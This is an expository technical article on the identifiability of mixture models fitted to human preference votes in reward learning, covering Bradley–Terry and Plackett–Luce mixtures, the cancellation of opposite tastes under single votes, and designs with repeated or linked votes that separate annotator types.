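# Identifiability and multiple optima in mixtures of preference models fitted to human feedback

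## The mixture model, and three reasons a fit may not be unique

Reward learning from comparisons turns people's judgements into a numerical objective for an AI system. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. A statistical procedure uses many such votes to estimate a reward function, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and developers then train the system to produce answers with high scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for adapting language models to human preferences, works this way and usually fits a single reward function for everybody. In a mixture of preference models, annotators instead belong to a few hidden types, each with its own reward function, and the fit estimates those functions and each type's share of the annotators. The fit may not be unique, because quite different sets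 of types can account for the same votes equally well. Even when only one set does, a computer search may miss it.

### From votes to rewards

The usual link between rewards and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the reward difference:

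$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 a 95 per cent chance. For annotators who rank more than two answers there is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking as a sequence of best-of-the-rest choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r(x,y_l)}}.$$

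*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) compares this to drawing balls from a bag. Each answer is a ball with a weight (here $e^{r}$). Each draw takes one of the remaining balls with probability proportional to its weight, and the order of drawing is the ranking. With two balls, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The reward function may be a neural network, but much of the theory uses a linear one, $r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\beta$ is a vector of weights and $\psi$ is a vector of known features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, suggest relevance, informativeness and style as features. Two annotators who see the same qualities in an answer can then disagree about it if one cares mostly about relevance and the other about style. *Learning Multimodal Rewards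 from Rankings* (2021) combines the linear form with a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, for trajectories of a dynamical system.

Neither model fixes the level of the rewards, because the probabilities depend only on differences between rewards and stay the same when a constant is added to all of them. Statisticians choose the constant by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero, which is enough if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. In RLHF the two answers being compared share a prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore treats reward comparisons as meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. In a mixture, each type also has its own free constants, so a higher fitted reward for type 1 than for type 2 doesn't show that type 1 likes the answer more.

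### Why fit several reward functions

When people disagree, a single reward function fits an average of their choices, which can serve some of them badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than chance. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved that the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model has a lower bound that grows with the spread in choice probabilities between types of annotator, however flexible the reward function is.

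A mixture does not predict every vote better than a single model. Suppose that half the annotators choose A over B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A single model can predict 0.5 for the next anonymous vote, the same as the true mixture. The mixture predicts better on this pair only if we know something about the voter. Over several pairs, a mixture can also represent patterns that a single model cannot. If three equal groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward function can reproduce this cycle.

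### Two likelihoods

Let $\alpha_k$ be the share of type $k$, out of $K$ types, and $r_k$ its reward function. Write $p_k(i,j)$ for the probability that a member of type $k$ would cast vote $j$ of annotator $i$ the way that annotator did. If the data record who cast each vote, the likelihood is

$$L_{\text{with identities}} = \prod_{i} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \prod_{j} p_k(i,j).$$

Each annotator has one type throughout. The product over a person's votes sits inside the sum over types, and all of those votes bear jointly on which type the person belongs to. Without a record of identities the likelihood is

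$$L_{\text{without identities}} = \prod_{i} \prod_{j} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, p_k(i,j),$$

where every vote has a sum of its own, as if a fresh stranger had cast it.

These are different models of the data. Suppose every annotator in the two equal groups above judges the pair A, B twice. With identities, the probability that a person chooses A both times is ½ · 0.9² + ½ · 0.1² = 0.41. Without identities, the formula gives 0.5² = 0.25. If everybody were instead indifferent and picked A half the time, both formulas would give 0.25. So these votes can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one only when the model uses identities. The 0.16 difference in the divided population is the covariance between a person's two answers, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that this covariance equals the variance of the choice probability between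 types, provided that a person's repeated answers are independent given the type. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent breaks that condition and inflates the apparent disagreement.

The two likelihoods are the same when each annotator votes once, because no annotator then has several vote probabilities to multiply together. *Single-vote data* will mean either one two-way comparison per annotator or votes with no record of which came from the same person.

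Existing methods use both likelihoods. Chidambaram and colleagues give each annotator one hidden type and multiply over that annotator's votes; their method trains one language model per type directly on the preferences, with no separate reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same product but assign each person outright to the type for which it is highest, ignoring the shares. Shen and colleagues use one sum per vote and let the shares vary with the prompt. This is defensible for their data, because they built two of their training sets from ratings on separate dimensions of quality, and a hidden "type" there is closer to a criterion than to a person. Applied to a stable population of annotators, the same formula discards the information about which opinions occur together in the same person.

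Rankings are an intermediate case. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) both draw a type for each ranking. But a ranking is more informative than a set of anonymous votes. An ordered list of $n$ items contains $n-1$ pairwise preferences that certainly come from the same person, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*.

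The record of identities can be as simple as a link between two votes by the same annotator, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) counts as the minimal form of annotator information. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several annotators per item and keep their individual labels; in PRISM, for example, no two people rate the same item. This does not in itself prevent the use of the likelihood with identities, which needs several votes per person but not several people per item.

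### Averaging choices and averaging rewards

Both likelihoods average the types' choice probabilities. Some models with "mixture" in their name average rewards instead, and the difference is easy to overlook. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, learn rewards for simulated robots from comparisons of trajectories. Four expert networks each score a trajectory, a further network computes weights from the trajectory itself, and the weighted sum of the scores goes into one Bradley–Terry formula. With fixed weights, and with $\Delta_k$ for the reward difference between two options according to type or expert $k$, the contrast is between

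$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(\Delta_k) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \Delta_k\Big).$$

Suppose two types have equal shares and reward differences of 4 and −1. Mixing their choices gives a probability of 0.63, while averaging their rewards first gives 0.82. A strong preference can shift the average reward a lot, but in a mixture of choices a type can add at most its share to the probability.

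PrefMoE is a single Bradley–Terry model with an elaborate reward function, so it cannot represent the majority cycle described above. Its preference loss also does not separate the experts from one another, because any change to them that preserves the weighted sum leaves the predictions unchanged. The experts are therefore not estimates of types of annotator. PrefMoE had the best average result in all three benchmark domains where Yuan and colleagues tested it, which may be enough for someone who wants one robust reward.

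### Three sources of ambiguity

*Label switching* is the renumbering of the types. If type 1 has 70 per cent of the annotators and likes short answers, while type 2 has 30 per cent and likes long ones, exchanging the numbers 1 and 2 gives the same fit. With $K$ types there are $K!$ numberings, 2 for two types and 120 for five, all with exactly the same likelihood. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022), a paper on models with hidden variables, calls the issue "inevitable but trivial". Renumbering doesn't change what a single fit means, but it spoils any calculation that pairs type 1 of one run with type 1 of another.

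*Non-identifiability* is more serious because parameters that differ in more than the numbering of the components give the same distribution of data. In an example from Li and colleagues, half the annotators rank four answers ABCD and half rank them BADC. Rankings of any two or three of the answers would have the same frequencies if half the annotators held the order ABDC and half BACD. From these rankings, one can infer that half the annotators put A above B and that half put C above D, but not whether they are the same people. Collecting more rankings of three answers would not help, however many there were. Rankings of all four would help, and so would votes on A against B and on C against D if the data recorded that the same annotator cast both.

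A *local optimum* is a parameter setting that no small change improves, even though a distant setting fits better. For instance, in a population with three real types, a search may settle on a solution that lumps two of them together and splits the third in half. A single Bradley–Terry model with one score per item does not have this problem, because its log-likelihood is concave. Fang and colleagues note that the objective for a mixture is not concave. The competing solutions here have different likelihoods, and the problem is that the search stopped at a worse one.

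| Problem | How two fits differ | More votes of the same kind | More starting values | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label switching | Numbering only | No cure | No cure | Cures it |
| Non-identifiability | Rewards or shares, at equal likelihood | No cure; another kind of feedback may help | No cure, but may expose it | No cure |
| Local optima | Rewards or shares, and likelihood | No reliable cure | Often cures it | No cure |

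Sampling error can look like non-identifiability. Two fits may have nearly equal likelihoods because the sample is too small, even though the model is identifiable. In that case, more votes of the same kind help.

### Strict and generic identifiability

A mixture is identifiable in the strict sense if no two admissible parameter settings give the same distribution of data, unless they differ only in how the types are numbered. The definition that Zhao and colleagues use also requires the types to be distinct and their shares positive, because a type with a share of zero can have any reward function, and two types with identical rewards can divide their joint share in any proportion. Fitting three types to a population that has only two leads to these degenerate cases.

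Strict identifiability fails if there is even one exceptional parameter setting. Generic identifiability allows exceptions as long as they form a set of measure zero, like a line within a plane, so a setting drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) popularized the notion in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, where they argue that inference remains meaningful under it. Two types of equal size with exactly opposite rewards are one such exception, because their combined votes split evenly on every pair, however strong their views. Zhang and colleagues could still prove generic identifiability for two Bradley–Terry types and at least five items. Both definitions assume that the distribution of the data is known, as if from infinitely many votes. How many votes a real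 fit needs, and whether a search will find the answer, are separate questions.

This distinction affects published results. In 2008 Gormley and Murphy fitted four types to ballots from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues showed that this model is not strictly identifiable, and their proof of generic identifiability requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit those ballots just as well. Zhao and colleagues ask researchers who make such interpretations to argue that the fit is unique.

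A generic guarantee offers limited protection in reward learning. Real populations are not random draws from parameter space and may lie in or near the exceptional set, since two camps of similar size with opposed views are common. Near that set, very different parameters give almost the same data, so only an enormous sample could separate them. The theorems also may not cover the models in use. The results for Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce mixtures give every item a free score, but when there are many items, a linear reward with a handful of features allows only a small subset of those scores. That subset may have measure zero, in which case a theorem about almost all scores does not automatically apply to it. With a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, so it makes more sense to ask whether the data identify each type's reward function, up to its free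 constants, rather than the weights.

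## What one comparison per annotator can reveal

Suppose that annotators have linear rewards and that two types have exactly opposite tastes. One type has the weights $b$ and the other has $-b$, so whatever the one rewards in an answer, the other penalises to the same degree. Let $s$ be the probability that an annotator with weights $b$ prefers A in some pair. An annotator with weights $-b$ then prefers A with probability $1-s$. If 70 per cent of the population have weights $b$ and 30 per cent have $-b$, the expected fraction of votes for A, or *vote share*, is

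$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s.$$

Now take a population in which 40 per cent have weights $b$ and the other 60 per cent have no preference and choose at random. Its vote share is

$$0.4s + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.3 + 0.4s.$$

The two populations give the same vote probabilities for every pair of answers, whatever the value of $s$. So when each annotator votes only once, no number of votes can distinguish a population with a 30 per cent dissenting minority from one with no dissenters.

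Many other populations have the same vote shares. One has 50 per cent with weights $b$, 10 per cent with $-b$ and 40 per cent who are indifferent. Another has 40 per cent with weights $b$, 30 per cent with $c$ and 30 per cent with $-c$. The votes of the last two groups cancel, so $c$ can be any vector. The votes therefore don't determine what 60 per cent of the annotators want, or even which qualities of an answer they disagree about. A population with a single type also fits, if everybody has weights $b$ but guesses 60 per cent of the time.

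### Why opposite tastes cancel

The logistic function is one half plus an odd function, which is a function that changes sign when its argument does:

$$\sigma(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + h(t), \qquad h(-t) = -h(t).$$

Write $f(\beta)$ for the distribution of weights in the population and $d = \psi(x,A) - \psi(x,B)$ for the difference in features between the two answers. If the pairs that annotators see do not depend on their weights, the vote share is

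$$P(d) = \int \sigma(\beta^\top d)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta = \tfrac{1}{2} + \int h(\beta^\top d)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

Substituting $-\beta$ for $\beta$ turns the last integral into $-\int h(\beta^\top d)\, f(-\beta)\, d\beta$. Both forms have the same value, so their average does too:

$$P(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\int h(\beta^\top d)\,\big[f(\beta) - f(-\beta)\big]\, d\beta.$$

The votes therefore depend on $f$ only through $f(\beta) - f(-\beta)$, which is twice the odd part of $f$. This difference measures how far the people with weights $\beta$ outnumber the people with weights $-\beta$. The sum $f(\beta) + f(-\beta)$ does not affect the votes. In the opening example, the difference is 0.4 in both populations (0.7 − 0.3 in one and 0.4 − 0 in the other).

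Replacing the logistic curve with another does not help. If the probability of choosing A depends only on the reward difference, and the order of presentation has no effect, then swapping A and B must turn a probability $p$ into $1-p$, so the curve must be one half plus an odd function.

Economists met the same problem in random-coefficients models, where each consumer has personal weights on the features of goods and the analyst tries to recover the distribution of those weights from purchases. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, studied choices between two options without assuming a shape for the distribution. They showed that the choice probability equals one half plus a transform of the distribution's odd part, so adding a suitable even function to the distribution does not change any choice probability.

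### When a finite mixture is still unique

Some mixtures can still be identified without the even part. With a finite number of types, $f(\beta) - f(-\beta)$ consists of spikes, one of height $\alpha_k$ at each type's weights $\beta_k$ and one of height $-\alpha_k$ at $-\beta_k$. If no two types are exact opposites and no type is indifferent, none of these spikes overlap, so the locations and heights of the positive spikes give the types' weights and shares.

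For this to be useful, the votes must determine the spikes. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, supply most of the argument. Expand the logistic function around zero:

$$\sigma(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{t}{4} - \tfrac{t^3}{48} + \tfrac{t^5}{480} - \dots$$

Setting $t = \beta^\top d$ and averaging over the population gives

$$P(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}E[\beta^\top d] - \tfrac{1}{48}E[(\beta^\top d)^3] + \dots$$

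If feature differences vary continuously around zero in every direction, the derivatives of $P$ at $d=0$ are known and give the average of every odd power of the weights, including products of odd total degree such as $\beta_1\beta_2^2$, but of no even power. In the opening example with a single feature, both populations have an average weight of $0.4b$ and an average cube of $0.4b^3$. The average square is $b^2$ in one and $0.4b^2$ in the other, but the derivatives do not depend on it.

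Odd powers are enough to determine the heights of finitely many spikes. For any chosen spike, some polynomial equals one at that spike and zero at all the others, so the sum of its values at the spikes, weighted by their heights, is the height of the chosen spike. The polynomial's even terms add nothing to this sum because each spike has a mirror image of opposite sign.

So a finite mixture is unique, apart from the numbering of its types, if rewards are linear, feature differences vary continuously around zero, no two types are exact opposites and no type is indifferent. This holds even if the alternatives can include opposite or indifferent types, because any matching mixture must contain all the positive spikes, which already account for the whole population. If the positive spikes add up to less than 100 per cent, some annotators must be indifferent or have exact opposites. With unlimited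 votes in the opening example, an analyst could learn that 60 per cent of the population cancels out, but not which opposite or indifferent types make up that 60 per cent.

The econometric theorems are consistent with this. For choices between two options, Bajari and colleagues recover only the odd moments, the averages of odd powers. To get the rest, they assume that a person's weights on different features are statistically independent, so that, for example, $E[\beta_2^2] = E[\beta_1\beta_2^2]/E[\beta_1]$. This assumption suits annotator types poorly, because a type is a set of weights that occur together. Their main theorem requires two goods and the option of buying neither, which makes three options. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) presents the result for multinomial choice, so its title should not be taken to cover single votes on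 pairs.

Gautier and Kitamura also obtained uniqueness, without assuming a particular distribution for the noise, but they required feature differences to range over the whole space and weight vectors to lie within one hemisphere. When the noise is logistic, the hemisphere condition means that some combination of features appeals to everyone, as a lower price does to shoppers. Gautier and Le Pennec (2011), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model by needlet thresholding*, weakened this condition to $f(\beta)f(-\beta) = 0$, so that a weight vector and its opposite never both occur. Three types whose weights point 120 degrees apart in a plane satisfy the weaker condition, although no combination of features appeals to all three. These theorems concern distributions with a density, so they do not directly cover a handful of types, but the spikes require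 the same condition.

Allen and Rehbeck (2020) report in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* that earlier proofs needed either a feature with a very wide range or a known (or at least parametric) noise distribution. Reward learning normally takes the second option by assuming the logistic curve. It still needs continuous features. Bajari and colleagues knew of no work on random weights for discrete features, and many natural features of answers are discrete. For example, an answer either cites a source or doesn't, so the difference between two answers on this feature can only be −1, 0 or 1.

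When preferences vary continuously rather than by type, ambiguity is usual. A bell-shaped distribution of weights gives positive density to every vector and its opposite, so some even function can always be added to it without changing the predicted choices. Assuming a normal distribution can remove the ambiguity, but only because the assumed shape supplies the missing information. For one feature with mean weight $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_\beta^2$, the average cube is $\mu^3 + 3\mu\sigma_\beta^2$, which determines the variance unless $\mu$ is zero.

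### Two results that seem to conflict

Chidambaram and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.1 that single binary votes do not identify the distribution of weights. Zhang and colleagues show that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable, even when nobody knows the shares or which votes came from the same person. Both results are correct, although they seem to contradict each other.

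The proof of Lemma 4.1 uses a single example, a 50/50 split between $\beta$ and $-\beta$, which gives even votes for every $\beta$. This refutes strict identifiability but not generic identifiability, which allows exceptions. The populations in the opening example are also exceptions, because each has just two types, either $b$ and $-b$ or $b$ and zero, and a random draw of the types' scores would produce neither pair.

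Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights, including the continuous ones for which ambiguity is normal, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow exactly two types, which rules out most of the rival populations. A practitioner who fits two types relies on the same restriction, and if the real population has a third type or a continuum, the theorem does not apply.

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences however large the dataset, which is too strong for finite mixtures without opposite or indifferent types. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make a broader claim in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods. They state without proof that pairwise preferences from heterogeneous annotators cannot identify the latent distribution, and that rankings of three or more responses are "necessary for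 identification". The 50/50 example cannot support this claim, which does not account for the generic result. The claim also covers data in which each annotator casts many votes, although Chidambaram and colleagues show that an annotator's choice probabilities on sufficiently varied pairs determine that annotator's weights.

The exceptional case still causes serious problems when it occurs. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each compared one pair of phrases from a personality inventory, with each phrase scored on five traits. Two personalities, each with 30 per cent of the users, had exactly opposite weights on these traits, and a third had the remaining 40 per cent. The opposite personalities cancel out, so the votes contain no information about either one's preferences.

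| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture fitted to single binary votes | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One model for everybody | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Models trained with the true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The mixture did hardly better than chance on the two opposite personalities, and on the third it did slightly worse than one model for everybody. The models with true labels also had more data, so lack of identifiability may not explain the whole gap between them and the mixture. But the gap is about 22 to 25 percentage points for the opposite personalities and 6 for the third, which is the pattern the theory predicts.

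### How the proof for two types works

Zhang and colleagues treat identifiability as a question about the number of solutions to a system of equations. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the positive Bradley–Terry weights of item $i$ in the two types (the exponentials of the rewards), and $p$ for the share of the first type, the vote share for item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$\eta_{ij} = p\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j} + (1-p)\,\frac{b_i}{b_i+b_j}.$$

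Suppose an analyst knows every $\eta_{ij}$ exactly. The mixture is identifiable if the equations have only two solutions, the true one and the same one with the types renumbered.

Multiplying out the denominators turns the equations into polynomials. Their solutions can be counted by computing a Gröbner basis, an equivalent system of polynomials, much as one uses row reduction for linear equations. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a system has at least $\ell$ solutions for almost all parameter values, and exactly $\ell$ at one suitable value, then it has exactly $\ell$ for almost all values. To apply this with $\ell = 2$ to five items, they chose the weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with a share of 0.3, and used the computer-algebra program Magma to confirm that there were exactly two solutions.

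The test value must avoid points where a coefficient of the Gröbner basis vanishes, because the number of solutions can change there. For example, the equation $(1-tx)x = 0$ has one solution when $t=0$ and two for any other $t$, so a test at $t=0$ would give the wrong count for every other value. For more than five items, the proof uses induction. Once the earlier weights are known, the comparisons with a new item give linear equations for its two weights.

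Counting equations and unknowns shows why the theorem requires at least five items. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair's vote share gives one equation. A mixture of $K$ types has $K(n-1)$ free scores and $K-1$ free mixing shares, for a total of $Kn-1$ unknowns.

| Types | Items | Vote shares | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 17 |
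| 3 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 28 | 31 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 35 |

With more unknowns than equations, a continuum of different mixtures fits the same votes. Fitting $K$ types therefore requires at least $2K+1$ items, which is five for two types and seven for three. At that minimum, only one equation is left over to test the model, so a good fit to five items is weak evidence that two types exist.

Enough equations do not guarantee a unique solution, because some may repeat information in the others. Zhang and colleagues resolved this question by computation for two types, but left three or more to future work. For three types, at least seven items are therefore needed, but seven may not be enough.

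If each answer has a free score, RLHF data with two answers per prompt give fewer equations than unknowns. Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so each new prompt gives one vote share but adds $K$ unknowns, and collecting more prompts makes the shortfall larger. For the equations to catch up, each prompt would need at least $2K+1$ answers, with votes on all their pairs. A mixture fitted to two answers per prompt therefore depends entirely on the reward function to connect the prompts, through shared features or shared network weights. With a fixed list of features, the number of unknowns stops growing, and identifiability then depends on the condition on opposite and indifferent types instead of the count.

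### What a single pair leaves open

The arguments so far combine many pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers one pair at a time and assumes no formula for the choice probabilities. It also allows for annotators who have no preference but must answer anyway. Code a vote for A as 1, a vote for B as −1 and the absence of a preference as 0. The paper defines three quantities:

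- $\mu$, the average response, which equals the vote share for A minus the vote share for B;
- $\tau$, the variance between annotators' own average responses, which measures lasting disagreement;
- $\alpha$, the probability that an annotator has no preference (a separate use of the letter from the shares $\alpha_k$).

Anonymous votes determine $\mu$. Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives every combination of the other two that remains possible:

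$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

The range is widest for an even split, where $\mu=0$, and only a unanimous vote removes the ambiguity. In an even split, every annotator may be wavering between the two answers, with some reason to prefer each, which is noise ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$). Half may always choose A and half always B, which is lasting disagreement ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$). Or nobody may have a preference, and they all choose at random because the interface requires a choice ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$). A vote of 70 to 30 gives $\mu=0.4$, so anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of annotators may have no preference. At the upper limit, 40 per cent always choose A and the rest guess, as in the opening example with $s=1$.

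The theorem assumes that people without a preference choose A and B equally often, which favours the binary vote. If these people tend to pick the first answer on the screen, even $\mu$ no longer measures the real balance of preferences. The paper also concludes that when two populations have the same vote shares, any test to distinguish them using only anonymous votes must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Repeated questions, an option to abstain and rankings can each remove part of the ambiguity.

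A single pair gives no evidence about types, so when each annotator votes once, all the evidence comes from comparing votes across pairs and depends on the assumed choice curve. With linear rewards, this evidence can be very weak. In the series above, a mixture and a single type with the same average weights have the same linear term and first differ in the cubic term. At a reward difference of 0.5, the linear term moves the vote share by 12.5 percentage points and the cubic term by about a quarter of a point. Pairs of similar answers therefore give evidence about the average weights and almost nothing else. Larger differences give more evidence about types, but the fit then depends on people following the logistic curve closely. If they make careless mistakes on easy pairs, the fitted mixture may include an additional type that only reflects those mistakes.

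### Close to an exceptional case

A small calculation shows how many votes it can take to identify types that are nearly opposite. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators give a single feature a weight of 1 and 30 per cent give it −1.2. Because these weights are not exact opposites, unlimited votes on continuously varying pairs would identify the types. The comparison is with a population in which 40 per cent give the feature a weight of 0.88 and 60 per cent are indifferent to it.

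| Feature difference | Vote share for A (%), 70/30 population | Vote share for A (%), 40/60 population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 69.0 | 68.9 |

The vote shares differ by at most 0.2 percentage points at any feature difference, even though 30 per cent of annotators in one population want the opposite of what the majority wants and nobody in the other does. Estimating a vote share of 60 per cent with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 240,000 votes. Telling these two populations apart would therefore take hundreds of thousands of single votes, and more if the second population's weight and shares were tuned for an even closer match. The votes would also have to follow the logistic curve to within a fraction of a percentage point, which nobody can expect of human judgements.

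The difficulty is more general when the distribution of weights is unrestricted. Gautier and Kitamura point out that the map from choice probabilities back to the distribution is not continuous, even under conditions that make the distribution unique. An arbitrarily small error in the vote shares can therefore produce a large error in the estimate, and they smooth the estimate to control this. Gautier and Le Pennec work out how fast the problem grows with the number of features. In their setting, the effect of fine detail in the distribution on the choice probabilities shrinks in proportion to the scale of the detail raised to the power (d + 1)/2, where d is the number of features. With ten features, detail that is twice as fine has an effect about 45 times smaller. Restricting the fit to a few types removes most of that detail from the problem, but the example above shows that the difficulty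 can remain with only two types and one feature.

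## Choosing feedback that separates the types

Having each annotator vote twice on the same pair can make it easy to distinguish two populations that single votes can hardly tell apart. Suppose again that in one population 70 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 30 per cent give it −1.2, while in the other 40 per cent give it 0.88 and 60 per cent are indifferent to it. On a pair with a feature difference of 2, A wins 64 per cent of the votes in both populations. But 54.5 per cent of annotators in the first would choose A twice in a row, against 44.1 per cent in the second. With 200 annotators this gap is about three standard errors, whereas distinguishing the populations by single votes would take hundreds of thousands of votes.

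### The same question twice

A repeated question is the simplest design to analyse, because it needs no reward function. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* turns the covariance between a person's two answers into a comparison of two rates of disagreement. Let $p_k$ be the probability that type $k$ chooses A, and $\bar p$ its average over the population. Two people drawn at random disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One person's two answers disagree with probability $2p_k(1-p_k)$, averaged over the types. The difference is

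$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_k \alpha_k\, 2p_k(1-p_k) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_k).$$

The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's repeated answers disagree, measures how far the types differ. If half the annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, two people disagree 50 per cent of the time and one person's repeated answers disagree 18 per cent of the time. The 32-point difference comes from lasting disagreement between the types. If everybody were indifferent, both rates would be 50 per cent and the difference would be zero.

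The formula holds only if annotators make a fresh judgement each time. Suppose everybody is indifferent, but 64 per cent of annotators remember their first choice and repeat it. The other 36 per cent contradict themselves half the time, so 18 per cent of all annotators do so, the same as in the divided population. Asking the second time some days later, with the two answers in the opposite order, should weaken the effect of memory, though two votes per person are not enough to tell whether it has worked.

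Estimating each question separately also takes many repeated votes. The paper's variance $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1, equals $4\,\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$. Its worst-case error bound requires about 3,500 repeated votes and 14,000 single votes to estimate $\tau$ on one question to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. By ordinary standard errors, about 400 repeated votes are enough when there are plenty of single votes to estimate the average. Even so, the paper's intended design is sensible, with single votes as the main source of data and repeats on a smaller subset.

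### Two votes measure disagreement, not types

The variance of $p_k$ does not determine the types. A population in which 40 per cent of annotators choose A with probability 0.990 and 60 per cent with probability 0.173 has the same variance, up to rounding, as the 50/50 population above.

| Probability of | Shares 0.5 and 0.5, probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | Shares 0.4 and 0.6, probabilities 0.990 and 0.173 |
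|---|---|---|
| A in one vote | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A in both of two votes | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| A in all three of three votes | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| A in exactly two of three votes | 0.135 | 0.057 |

Both populations give the same distribution of votes if each person votes only once or twice. With suitable choice probabilities, the type that favours A could make up any share from 39 to 61 per cent and still produce the same two-vote frequencies. A third vote distinguishes the populations, and people who split their three votes between the options are the most informative. Among 200 annotators, the expected number who choose A exactly twice is 27 in the first population and 11 in the second.

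Separating more types requires more repeated votes on the same pair. With $R$ votes, the data determine the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^R$. A mixture of $K$ types has $K$ choice probabilities and $K-1$ free shares, so at least $2K-1$ votes are necessary.

That number is also sufficient. Two mixtures of at most $K$ types contain at most $2K$ different choice probabilities between them. If the mixtures agree on the averages of all powers from $p^0$ to $p^{2K-1}$, the differences between their shares satisfy $2K$ linear equations in at most $2K$ unknowns. The coefficients are powers of distinct numbers and form an invertible Vandermonde matrix, so every difference must be zero.

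Separating two types therefore takes three votes from each person, three types take five, and four types take seven. Few people will give seven fresh judgements of the same two answers. Even then, the votes show only the types' opinions about that pair, so two types that agree on it can't be told apart.

### Different questions for the same person

Annotators normally judge many different pairs anyway, so recording who cast each vote costs them nothing. For two types, three different pairs are enough, and one can write down the solution. Let $\alpha$ be the share of type 1, and let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the two types' probabilities of choosing A in pair $j$. With votes coded as 1 or 0, the covariance between a person's votes on pairs $i$ and $j$ is

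$$c_{ij} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

Now take each of the three votes, subtract the average vote on that pair, and multiply the results. The average of this product over annotators is

$$c_{123} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha)\,\delta_1\delta_2\delta_3.$$

The differences drop out of the ratio

$$\frac{c_{123}^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

which determines $\alpha$, apart from the numbering of the types. Next, $c_{12}c_{13}/c_{23} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\delta_1^2$ gives the size of $\delta_1$, and similar ratios give the other two. The vote shares then yield the choice probabilities.

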